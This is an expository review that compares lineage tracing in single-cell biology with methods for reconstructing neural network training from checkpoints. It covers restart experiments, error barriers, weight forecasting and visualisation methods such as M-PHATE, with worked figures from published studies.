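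Cells also sometimes silence inserted DNA, so the barcode stays in the genome but disappears from the mRNA. If this were equally common in all cell types, clones would only look smaller. But if sequencing detects the barcode in 80% of neutrophils and 40% of monocytes, a clone with equal numbers of each will appear to contain twice as many neutrophils as monocytes. Jiang and colleagues compared detection rates across their data sets and found that some of them showed a trade-off between detection rate and the number of different barcodes. Two methods detected a barcode in every cell but had only 8 and 87 different barcodes.

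Even a perfect record of descent can't separate cells' choice of fate from their growth. A clone with twice as many monocytes as neutrophils may come from a founder that was more likely to produce monocytes, or from one that was equally likely to produce either but whose monocytes divided one extra time. Wang and Klein show that both cases give the same table of descendants. Blood samples from patients add another ambiguity, because a clone's make-up can change when some of its cells move into a tissue.

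Some tissues also don't allow the sister design. The organoid researchers could not remove half of a three-dimensional structure and let the other half continue, so they harvested separate batches on days 4 and 8, and no clone was sampled on both days. When there is only one sampling time, the analyst has to decide which cells to treat as the earlier population. CoSpar's *In vivo hematopoiesis (DARLIN data)* (2023), a worked example with cells from mice, labels the progenitors by hand as the earlier population and all other cells as the later one, so the analyst supplies the direction of the result.

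Finally, clones show what cells did under the conditions of the experiment. In a dish, researchers choose the signals, so cells have no chance to respond to others they would meet in the body. Transplantation can also change what cells do. *Deciphering the Complexities of Adult Human Steady State and Stress-Induced Hematopoiesis* warns that moving barcoded blood stem cells into another mouse can greatly speed up the production of red cells and several kinds of white cell, compared with an undisturbed animal. Agreement with clones from a dish therefore tests a method only under that dish's conditions, and testing its predictions for bone marrow requires barcoding cells in the marrow itself.

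## How much of a training run can be rebuilt from a few checkpoints?

Biologists use barcodes to work out which cells are related. Researchers who study a training run already know that each checkpoint descends from the one before, but they lack a record of the training between saves. How much of that training they can reconstruct depends on what the developers saved besides the weights.

### Computing the drift and replaying the gap

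With the weights, the training data and the loss, a researcher can compute the gradient at a checkpoint. Repeating this on many batches gives both the drift and the diffusion. Suppose the gradient for one weight is 1, 2, 2 and 3 on four batches, and the learning rate is 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, the next step changes the weight by −0.2 on average, with a variance of 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.005. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, give the general version:

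dX = −∇L(X) dt + (αΣ(X))^½ dW

L is the loss, α is the learning rate and Σ is the covariance of the batch gradients. Biologists can recover drift and diffusion from snapshots only under strong assumptions, but one checkpoint is enough to recover both for a neural network in training.

The gradient describes only the next step, however. If a weight w has loss w²/2 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.99. A weight that starts at 1 is nearly 0 after 1,000 steps, whereas repeating the first step 1,000 times would take it to −9. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the gradient at one of them gives little information about most of the steps before the next.

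The researcher can instead run the training again from the earlier checkpoint. An exact replay needs the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the batches in their original order, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator. Even with all of these, parallel hardware can round the same sum differently, and small differences can grow. The researcher can check the replay against the next saved checkpoint, which it should match.

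If the developers release only the weights, everything else on that list becomes a hidden variable. Shou, Ding and Gao (2025), in *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, write the rule for an optimiser with momentum as

new average = μ × old average + (1 − μ) × gradient

new weights = old weights − α × new average

Suppose two networks have identical weights, a gradient of 1 and μ = 0.9, but their averages of past gradients are 2 and −2. Their new averages are 1.9 and −1.7, so they move in opposite directions. Only 0.5% of the old average remains after 50 steps, but Adam also keeps an average of squared gradients, usually with a decay factor of 0.999, and 37% of that remains after 1,000 steps. A run restarted without these averages takes different steps from the original while it rebuilds them.

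Researchers can rebuild the original order of Pythia's training data. A replay with another order gives a different possible run, which helps measure the effect of chance but doesn't show what happened in the original run.

### What falls between two saves

Suppose a model learns a fact at step 1,200, loses it at step 1,700 and learns it again at step 2,300. Checkpoints saved every 500 steps reveal all three events. If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, the fact is absent at steps 1,000 and 2,000 and present at step 3,000, so the model seems to have learned it once.

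Spacing also changes how often events appear to happen. If a model gains and loses a fact at random, with r changes per step on average, the probability that two saves Δ steps apart differ is

½ (1 − e^(−2rΔ))

With a true rate of one change per 1,000 steps, the results are:

| Steps between saves | Chance that the two saves differ | Apparent changes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.91 |
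| 256 | 20% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.05 |

Pythia has checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, but later ones are 1,000 steps apart. Longer gaps hide more of the changes that reverse between saves, so even if facts changed at a constant rate, a researcher who counted changes per step would conclude that they had become more stable. Dropping some early saves to make all intervals equal removes this false trend. Measurement noise inflates the count instead, because when a model's score hovers around the pass mark, each extra save is another chance to record a change that didn't happen.

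Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a whole stage of training. In a small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, previous-token heads developed during stage LM3, which lasted only from step 6,500 to step 8,500. Checkpoints saved every 5,000 steps would have missed LM3, since step 5,000 fell in LM2 and step 10,000 in LM4. The previous-token heads and the early part of LM4 would have seemed to develop together.

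The same problem affects the token-by-token drops in loss that Wang, Yang and colleagues measured. If checkpoints are widely spaced, all the drops between two consecutive checkpoints would look simultaneous, and a researcher could mistake them for a sudden change in the whole model.

### Inferring stages from measurements of the weights

When there are many checkpoints, researchers can look for stages without defining them in advance. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that a run is in one of a few unobserved states at each checkpoint, that the measurements in each state scatter around that state's average, and that the next state depends only on the present one. Fitting the model finds the averages and the probabilities of moving between states that best explain the measurements.

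The team trained 40 copies of each network from different seeds. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size (the L2 norm), mean and variance. They put these statistics on a common scale and chose the number of states with a criterion that penalises complexity.

One network, a small transformer, learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This task produces grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Every run began in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3, but by different routes:

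| Route | Drop in L2 norm on leaving state 1, in standard deviations | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 1.68 | Fastest |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.59 | Slower |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 2.08 | Slowest |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a moderate drop in the norm is associated with the earliest success on new examples. They call a state a "detour" if some runs succeed without visiting it and runs that spend longer in it take longer to succeed. Meeting this definition is weak evidence that the state causes the delay, because a slow run has to spend its extra time in some state. Their experiments are more informative, because destabilising the training of an image classifier created detours, and stabilising the grokking networks, for example by adding normalisation layers, removed them.

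The method always returns separate states, even when training has no sharp stages. Hu and colleagues describe learning in a standard image classifier as smooth, and all 40 runs passed through the same chain of states. The boundaries between those states probably just divide a continuous change at convenient points.

The routes may also depend on how far apart the saves are. A norm that falls gradually by 1.68 must first fall by 0.59, so a run that appears to jump from state 1 to state 3 may have crossed state 2 between two saves. However, state 2 also has typical values for the other 13 numbers, which the run may not have matched. Saving the fastest runs more often would help settle this.

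### Forecasting the final weights

Other methods try to predict where a run will end, so that developers can skip part of the training. Shou and colleagues describe several earlier attempts. Introspection (2017) and the Weight Nowcaster Network (WNN, 2023) predict weights a short way ahead, while LFD-2 predicts the final weights from the starting weights and one early checkpoint.

Their own method, Gradient Flow Matching (GFM), starts from the continuous version of gradient descent:

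dw/dt = −α(t) ∇L(w(t))

Saved runs rarely include gradients, so GFM uses the change between neighbouring saves instead. It adapts flow matching by training a neural network v on complete runs with weights w₀ to w_m, of which the forecaster will see only the part up to wₙ. The velocity targets for v are:

- w_{i+1} − w_i, during the part that the forecaster sees
- w_m − wₙ, after it

An extra penalty keeps the predicted final weights close to the real ones. After the last observed checkpoint, the target is the total remaining change in the weights, so GFM learns to move straight to the final weights. The other target is the change in a single step, so the two have different units. GFM forecasts the final weights but does not reconstruct the path between checkpoints.

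The first test used linear regression with two weights, a slope and an intercept. For each of five optimisers, Shou and colleagues made 50 runs of 199 steps, trained the forecasters on 30 of them and tested on the other 20. From the first five checkpoints, GFM predicted the final weights with a mean squared error of 0.013 to 0.021, depending on the optimiser. The error was 0.016 to 0.020 for a small transformer and above 2 for LFD-2.

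Most of GFM's accuracy here probably comes from the runs all ending in nearly the same place. The true slopes varied around 2 and the true intercepts around 1, each with a variance of 0.01, so always guessing 2 and 1 would have an error of about 0.01 per weight if the runs reached the true lines. All the runs also started from the same weights, so the starting point contained no information about which line a run was fitting. GFM's error was still only 0.023 to 0.025 when it saw just the starting point.

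A harder test used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. For each of two families of networks, the team used 60 runs for training and 40 for testing, and the forecasters again saw only the first five saves. The loss column gives the error of the forecast network on its actual task:

| Forecaster | Convolutional: weight error | Convolutional: loss | Transformer: weight error | Transformer: loss |
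|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 0.421 | 2.369 | 0.054 | 2.225 |
| LFD-2 | 0.421 | 2.381 | 0.054 | 2.226 |
| WNN | 0.365 | 3.605 | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
| GFM | 0.485 | 3.369 | 0.043 | 1.117 |

Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and every forecast for the convolutional networks was worse than that. For transformers, GFM was much better than uniform guessing and the other methods were barely better. WNN had the smallest weight error on the convolutional networks but one of the highest losses, so being close in weight space does not guarantee similar behaviour. Researchers who have the training data and want to know how a run developed later are better off continuing the training.

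### Many runs as a population

Saragih and colleagues apply trajectory inference from single-cell biology directly to network weights. They treat training as the movement of a population of networks from random weights to trained ones, and aim to generate working networks without training each one.

Imagine many runs, each following dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) from its own starting weights, and let p be the density of runs in weight space. For any smooth function f of the weights, the average of f over all runs changes at the rate

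d/dt ∫ f p dθ = −∫ (∇f · ∇L) p dθ = ∫ f ∇·(p∇L) dθ

The first step follows from the chain rule and the second from integration by parts, assuming that no runs cross the edge of the region. Since this holds for every f, the density must satisfy

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L)

This continuity equation is the population balance equation for cells with the velocity set to −∇L and no births or deaths. It ignores batch noise, so the only randomness comes from the starting weights.

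One way to learn the velocity from populations is action matching. It looks for a function s(x, t) whose gradient is the velocity, which for gradient descent is −L plus a constant. Ideally, the method would minimise the average of ½|∇s − v|², but the true velocity v is unknown. Expanding the square leaves one term that contains both ∇s and v, and the average of s over the population supplies it:

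d/dt E[s] = E[∂s/∂t + ∇s · v]

Adding this up over time from 0 to 1 turns the objective into

E₀[s] − E₁[s] + ∫ E[½|∇s|² + ∂s/∂t] dt

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the first and last populations. Every term is now an average over one population at one time, so the method needs no coupling.

JKOnet takes its name from Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, who showed in 1998 that a population moving down a potential can be described by a series of small optimisation problems. Each new population balances a lower average potential against the cost of moving there. For a single individual without noise, the best move satisfies

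∇V(x_{t+1}) + (x_{t+1} − x_t)/τ = 0

where V is the potential and τ the time step. If a weight moves from 2 to 1.9 with τ = 0.1, the slope of V at 1.9 must be 1. A later version, JKOnet*, trains a neural network for V by making the left side as small as possible over pairs of states. With cells, the pairs come from optimal transport. Saragih and colleagues used consecutive checkpoints instead and found that this worked better, which is unsurprising because those pairs are real.

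The method worked only on networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. It failed on those trained with Adam, which does not follow the slope of a potential.

The data also fit the theory only loosely. The equation describes many independent runs, but the published sampling procedure takes a single array of weights indexed by epoch and save point, not by run. The population at each epoch therefore appears to be a set of closely spaced saves from one run, which differ because of recent weight movement and batch noise.

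The main test was to generate all the weights of a small convolutional network, about 10,600 to 12,700 in total. The table gives each method's best accuracy (%). The baselines are ordinary training and p-diff, an earlier diffusion-based generator.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.38 | 98.93 | 53.88 |
| p-diff | 63.37 | 98.93 | 53.86 |
| Flow matching, start and end only | 62.52 | 98.52 | 53.49 |
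| The same, on compressed weights | 64.32 | 98.91 | 53.50 |
| Flow matching with three intermediate times | 63.34 | 98.62 | 53.53 |
| JKOnet* with four intermediate times | 63.35 | 98.57 | 53.21 |

Information about the path made little difference to final accuracy. It added at most 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, less than compressing the weights did. The loss did fall in fewer generation steps when the method used intermediate checkpoints. But when one generator covered four data sets, flow matching with intermediate times reached only 53.45% on CIFAR-10 without compression, while the simpler version reached 62.89%. Saragih and colleagues attribute the gap to the more complicated velocity field that comes with intermediate times.

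The generated weights were more useful as starting points. After one epoch of training on CIFAR-10, networks that started from JKOnet*'s generated weights reached 49.6% accuracy, compared with 36.3% from random weights. After 20 epochs, the accuracies were 56.7% and 51.4%. On MNIST, the randomly initialized networks had caught up by epoch 20.

These methods help to generate weights because a trained generator can produce a network quickly, without computing a loss gradient at every step. They help much less in explaining training. JKOnet* learns a potential that approximates the loss near the saved path, but a researcher with the training data can compute the real loss and its gradient there and anywhere else. An inferred gradient might be useful if the developers released checkpoints but kept the data private. However, JKOnet* would probably infer it incorrectly for a model trained with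 Adam.

### Identical functions, different weights

Combining separate runs creates a problem that does not arise within one run. The function |x| can be written with two hidden units:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Here relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. One network may learn hidden weights of (1, −1) and another (−1, 1). Both compute the target function exactly, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0), and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input.

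The same can happen to a population method. If half the runs end at each of two solutions, a flow that learns average velocities may send some networks towards a point between them. A layer of 64 units can be reordered in about 10⁸⁹ equivalent ways.

Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, deal with this by aligning the units before they train their generator. Reordering a layer leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's inputs are reordered in the same way:

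W₂ relu(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) relu(PW₁x)

W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, and P is a matrix that reorders the units. The alignment method, Git Re-Basin, takes one network as a reference and, for each of the others, looks for the order of units that gives the largest inner product with the reference. In the example, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have an inner product of −2. Swapping the second network's units raises this to 2 and makes the two networks match exactly. In a deeper network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, so the method solves one layer at a time and repeats. For transformers, the team used a related method, TransFusion, which also matches attention heads.

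They then trained a flow matching model on 100 finished networks, each from its own random start, and generated new ones. Alignment mattered mainly when the flow model was small:

| Networks | Width of flow model | Accuracy with alignment | Accuracy without | Accuracy of the original networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers (MNIST) | 64 | 57.8% | 25.5% | 96.3% |
| Digit classifiers (MNIST) | 512 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
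| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 128 | 69.1% | 41.2% | 83.3% |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 384 | 83.0% | 82.6% | 83.3% |

A large flow model can probably learn separate routes to differently ordered networks, while a small one blurs them together. Results for the small flow models varied widely between generated networks, with standard deviations of about 10 to 25 points.

Aligning networks by reordering their hidden units doesn't remove every difference between networks that compute the same function. For example, relu(x) + relu(−x) and ½ relu(2x) + relu(−x) both equal |x|, but no reordering turns the second network's hidden weights, (2, −1), into the first's, (1, −1).

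Gupta and colleagues used only finished networks, so they did not have to align whole training runs. Aligning a whole run would require one reordering of its units, applied to all of its checkpoints. If each checkpoint were aligned separately, a unit could change position between saves, and the run would appear to jump when nothing in the network had changed.

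## What is learned by restarting training from one checkpoint?

Biologists split a clone between two wells to learn how much of each cell's fate was settled before the split. Network training allows a cleaner version of this experiment, in which a researcher copies a checkpoint, continues each copy with a different data order or random seed, and compares the finished networks. If they are alike, the outcome was already fixed when the checkpoint was copied, whereas differences between them are due to chance afterwards.

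Sister cells may already differ when they are split, and biologists can't follow the cell whose early state they measured. Copies of a checkpoint have identical weights, and researchers can measure the exact state they start from. The copies also share any hidden variables, provided the checkpoint includes the optimiser's running averages. After the split, a biologist can give both wells the same medium but can't control random events inside each cell, whereas a researcher can choose every batch that each network is trained on. Network experiments are narrower, because each restart requires running the rest of training. Most studies therefore use only a few starting points, whereas Weinreb and colleagues followed thousands of clones at once.

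### The error barrier

The method comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They wanted to know when an image classifier commits itself to one solution, so they needed a rule for deciding whether two finished copies had found the same one. Their rule uses the networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂:

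barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

E is the share of images a network misclassifies, and α runs from 0 to 1. If each copy misclassifies 8% of images and the worst mixture misclassifies 30%, the barrier is 22 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 values of α, averaged over nine comparisons, and called a network stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

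When they made the copies at the very start of training, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, was stable. For the others, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Copying later made the barrier shrink and then disappear:

| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% | – | 1.7% |
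| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

The networks still had much to learn when they became stable, and ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were closer to their starting weights than to their final ones. However, the point at which a network becomes stable depends on the data used to measure error. When error was measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point the team tested.

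Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could shrink the barrier on its own. To check this, the team restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the state of the network when it is copied matters more than the training time remaining.

### How small a disturbance is enough?

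Frankle and colleagues trained their copies on different batches for the rest of the run, so their design mixes the network's own sensitivity with the accumulated effect of thousands of different batches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of different batches by giving both copies the same batches in the same order, on deterministic software, and disturbing the weights of one copy once.

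For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier between the finished networks. The same disturbances had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through the run. Halfway through, only a disturbance about a tenth as large as the starting weights left any barrier. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) also found that the sensitive period was very short and early, with the barrier close to zero if the copies separated after two to five epochs.

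A barrier can appear between networks that compute the same function, as it would between the two versions of |x| whose hidden units are in opposite orders. Kwok and colleagues tested for this by reordering the units of one copy to match the other. This did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different things. The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially, as it would in a textbook chaotic system. A wider, shallower network and a slower rise in the learning rate each made the start of training less sensitive, but even together they did not remove the effect.

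More training does not always make a network more stable if the task then changes. Kwok and colleagues trained published checkpoints of MultiBERT, a language model, further on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint from step 2,000,000 gave larger barriers than those from steps 20,000 and 200,000. Later checkpoints of another language model, OLMo, were also less stable than earlier ones when trained on mathematics problems.

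### Restarting language models

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) copied language models partway through training. The models read text one byte at a time. The researchers made copies after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes of training text per weight, then trained each copy to 200 bytes per weight, giving each the remaining text in a different order. To measure disagreement, they pooled the copies' predictions and recorded how far the pooled loss fell below the copies' average loss. This difference is zero if all the copies agree.

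They compared this gain with the gain from pooling fully independent runs. If b is the amount of training before the copies separate and T is the total, the share of the disagreement that disappears is about

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

The formula gives a loss of 8% for copies made at 1 byte per weight, 17% at 5, 34% at 25 and 70% at 125. Copies made halfway through training lose about 63%. By this measure the outcome narrows gradually, whereas the barrier in image classifiers showed an early cut-off. The formula must be wrong near the end of training, because it gives 86% at b = T, but copies made at the last step are identical and so do not disagree at all.

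Researchers can also train the copies on different data to test whether the data causes a difference. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a one-billion-weight OLMo-2 model after 49 billion tokens of training and trained six copies on 500 million more tokens each. Each copy's text came from a different source, such as ordinary web pages or discussions of harmful requests and how to answer them safely. All six then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, which pushes a model towards preferred answers.

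After instruction tuning, the copies scored within about a point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. After preference training, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The safety text made the drop smaller only if it came last, and the result held in a second family of models. Like the sister cells, the copies looked the same but had different futures. Here the researchers had the hidden variable, because it was in the weights, but the benchmarks didn't detect it. The three seeds behind these figures vary only the tuning stages, so they don't show how much the gap depends on the order of the text in those last 500 million tokens.

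### Three kinds of sameness

Two networks can have the same weights, make the same predictions, or reach their predictions by the same internal mechanism. Identical weights guarantee the other two, but networks with the same mechanism can have different weights, and networks that make the same predictions can use different mechanisms. For example, a network that has memorised a list of sums and one that has learned to add will agree on every sum in the list.

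Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, give a clear case in which the measures disagree. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using eight seeds and four conditions. The four runs from each seed were identical up to step 199 of 9,536, which the team confirmed by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. At step 200, three of the four runs received a batch of 256 rows with one row altered. The altered row contained a passage about a real person in one run, a passage about an invented person in another, and random characters in the third. The fourth run, the twin, received the original row.

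| Measure at the end of training | Altered run and its twin | Twins from different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235.0 | 532.9 | 44.1% |
| Barrier (in loss) | 0.148 | 4.930 | 3.0% |

One row moved the network's weights 44.1% as far as a new seed would, but the resulting barrier was only 3.0% of the barrier between seeds. The team detected no difference in held-out loss between the runs that saw the two prose passages. Neither ratio is exact. Networks from different seeds order their units differently, which inflates the distance between them, so 44.1% is too low. The barrier between seeds is already near the top of the range the loss can reach, which makes 3.0% harder to interpret.

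The networks did learn the passages. Fifty steps after the change, in all eight seeds, a network that had seen one passage predicted it better than a network that had seen the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage. The networks' weights, by contrast, had barely separated after fifty steps but had reached 92% of their final distance apart by step 5,049. That distance was about the same for prose and for random characters, so it contains almost no information about what the networks read.

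A barrier between two copies also doesn't always mean that their predictions differ more. In Frankle and colleagues' full-sized networks, two copies classified about the same number of images differently whether or not there was a barrier between them. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* reports that the distance between the copies' functions is smaller when they separate later in training, so the result may depend on how one measures differences in predictions. Accuracy also affects how often two networks agree. If each misclassifies 1,100 of 10,000 images, they can differ on at most 2,200, and if both improve, they will agree more often even if their remaining mistakes are unrelated.

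Mechanism is the hardest to compare. A common substitute is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their activations, regardless of the order of the units. Speck and Shepard found scores of 0.88 to 0.99 between seeds, although the activations of units with the same number were essentially unrelated. A high score is consistent with a shared mechanism, but to identify one, a researcher has to find the components that produce the behaviour, such as induction heads, and test them in both networks.

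### How many restarts are enough?

A branching probability is the chance that a run continued from a given checkpoint ends in a given outcome. If 3 of 10 restarts end in outcome A, the estimate is 30%. The lower end of the 95% interval is the probability p at which three or more A's would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 3 to 10

This gives p = 6.7%. Summing over k = 0 to 3 instead gives the upper end, 65.2%. Ten restarts are therefore too few to tell whether A is rare or the more likely outcome.

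| Restarts | Ending in A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0–31% |
| 10 | 3 | 7–65% |
| 20 | 6 | 12–54% |
| 100 | 30 | 21–40% |

Finding when a network commits is harder still, because it requires comparing checkpoints. If 3 of 10 restarts from one checkpoint end in A and 7 of 10 from a later one do, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

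Ten restarts form 45 pairs, but these aren't 45 independent comparisons, because each run appears in nine of them. Speck and Shepard make this point about their 28 pairs of twins, which come from eight runs. They also calculated the smallest effect their design would usually detect, 0.032 on the barrier, so readers can tell what their negative result rules out.

Many studies of language models use far fewer repeats. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) trained small models first on artificial languages and then on natural ones, and ran each set-up three times. In some set-ups the first stage helped in one run and hurt in another, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) used 20 seeds per setting to estimate how often corrupted text makes the loss shoot up and stay high. In one set of four runs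 that differed only in seed, two failed this way. None of the 20 runs on clean text failed, but this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

### Independent seeds

Those 20 runs started from scratch, so they estimate the probability of an outcome for a training recipe, while restarts estimate it for one checkpoint. Suppose half of all starting weights always lead to A and the other half never do. Independent seeds will give A about half the time, but restarts from any one checkpoint will all agree. If chance late in training determines the outcome instead, both experiments will give A about half the time. Only the restarts can distinguish these cases, and they need to come from several runs because one run's checkpoints may be unusual.

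*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) is the largest public set of independent language-model runs. It adds nine seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of 50 runs and about 7,000 new checkpoints. Training was mostly very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that one of these, seed 3 at 410 million weights, also differed in which texts helped it learn at each stage. A researcher who had only that run would have described its failure as normal development.

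In most of these runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. Extra versions of the 160-million-weight model are meant to change only one of them, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked whether they do. Where the starting weights should differ, the distance between the two weight vectors was about √2 times the length of each, as expected for unrelated random vectors of equal length. To check data order, the paper uses the rare tokens that have not yet appeared in a model's training data at an early checkpoint. Models trained on the text in the same order have the same unseen tokens, so the list of these tokens can help identify the order.

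Studies disagree about whether data order or starting weights cause more variation between training runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence* suggests that data order may add somewhat more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models with different starting weights disagreed only about 4% more when their data order differed too. Both results can be right, because once different starting weights have made the runs diverge, changing the data order adds little further variation.

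*Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten one-billion-weight models with different starting weights or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer with one run can therefore estimate which scores are unreliable without training more models, but cannot tell whether a model trained with another seed would have developed differently internally.

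Wang and colleagues saw an internal difference between training seeds of their small language model. A group of tokens separated from the main body of their map during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4. They did not examine the other seeds closely and don't know the cause. Restarting seed 1 from a series of its checkpoints would show when the separation became certain, which training from new seeds could not show, however many were used.

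## Do two-dimensional pictures of training show real trajectories?

Researchers often plot a training run in two dimensions, with a point for each checkpoint or hidden unit, and look for paths. These plots leave out most of the information about where the points lie, since a network's state has thousands or millions of dimensions. Biologists plot cells the same way and disagree about how far to trust the results.

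### Three ways to flatten data

A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps the two directions in which the points vary most and drops the rest, so it can bring points closer together but can't move them farther apart. Groups that are separate on the plot are therefore separate in the data, but groups that overlap may differ in a direction PCA dropped. The rule that points can't move farther apart holds only for straight-line distance. *Analysis of Evolving Cortical Neuronal Networks Using Visual Informatics* (2025) simulated a network of nerve cells whose activity patterns became more alike, measured by the angle between them, as the network matured. PCA could nevertheless make the mature patterns look more spread out.

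According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their new graph matches the original as closely as possible. This keeps broad neighbourhoods together, but the distances between groups mean little, and UMAP can separate points that were close.

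PHATE, which came from single-cell biology, uses random walks between similar points. It defines the distance between points i and j as

D(i, j) = ‖log Pᵗ(i) − log Pᵗ(j)‖

where Pᵗ(i) lists the probabilities that a walk from i is at each point after t steps. Because of the logarithms, the difference between 0.005 and 0.0005 counts as much as the difference between 0.5 and 0.05, so rarely visited points also affect the distance. PHATE then places the points so that their distances on the page match D as closely as possible. This suits continuous paths, but the picture depends on which points the analyst allows the walk to connect.

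### Hidden units through training

Gigante and colleagues adapted PHATE to hidden units by choosing those connections. Their method, M-PHATE, gives each unit one point per epoch. If T(τ, i) is the list of unit i's responses at epoch τ, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the strength of the link between two points is

- exp(−(‖T(τ, i) − T(τ, j)‖/σ)^α) for two units in the same epoch
- exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(υ, i)‖²/ε²) for one unit in two epochs
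- 0 for different units in different epochs

σ and ε set how quickly the links weaken with distance, and α sets the shape of that decline. In the picture of the digit classifier, which reached 96% accuracy on validation images, the epochs appear in order. The jumps between epochs are large at first and then shrink, and units that respond to the same digit cluster late in training.

To compare methods, the team measured what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the data were still among its ten nearest in the picture. They also correlated how fast the units moved in the picture with how fast the validation loss changed. (t-SNE is an older method that, like UMAP, concentrates on neighbours.)

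| Method | Neighbours kept within an epoch | Neighbours kept across epochs | Correlation with change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary PHATE | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| t-SNE with M-PHATE's links | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The network has 192 hidden units, so each unit has 191 possible neighbours in its epoch, and a random picture would keep about 5% (10/191) of its ten nearest. Ordinary PHATE and t-SNE do no better than this within an epoch. M-PHATE keeps about five times as many but still loses about three-quarters of them. The two neighbour scores favour M-PHATE because they measure exactly the relations it links. The correlation with the loss is better evidence because M-PHATE doesn't use the loss, although both rates tend to fall during training anyway.

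M-PHATE links each unit to itself across epochs, which builds continuity into the picture. A unit whose responses drift at random usually stays close to its own recent past, so M-PHATE will still draw it as an unbroken strand. A smooth strand is therefore not evidence that the unit developed steadily towards anything. If units 5 and 9 exchanged roles between two epochs, the picture would contain no direct link between the old unit 5 and the new unit 9. The links do record a real fact, since unit 5 is the same unit in every epoch, and they weaken when a unit changes abruptly.

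Gigante and colleagues also compared eight versions of a network, including some that could only memorise because their labels or images were random. Networks whose units were less spread out in the picture had a larger gap between training and validation loss (a rank correlation of −0.98). This relates the picture to a quantity measured separately from it, but the sample is small, and a similar measure of spread might have been computed directly from the activations.

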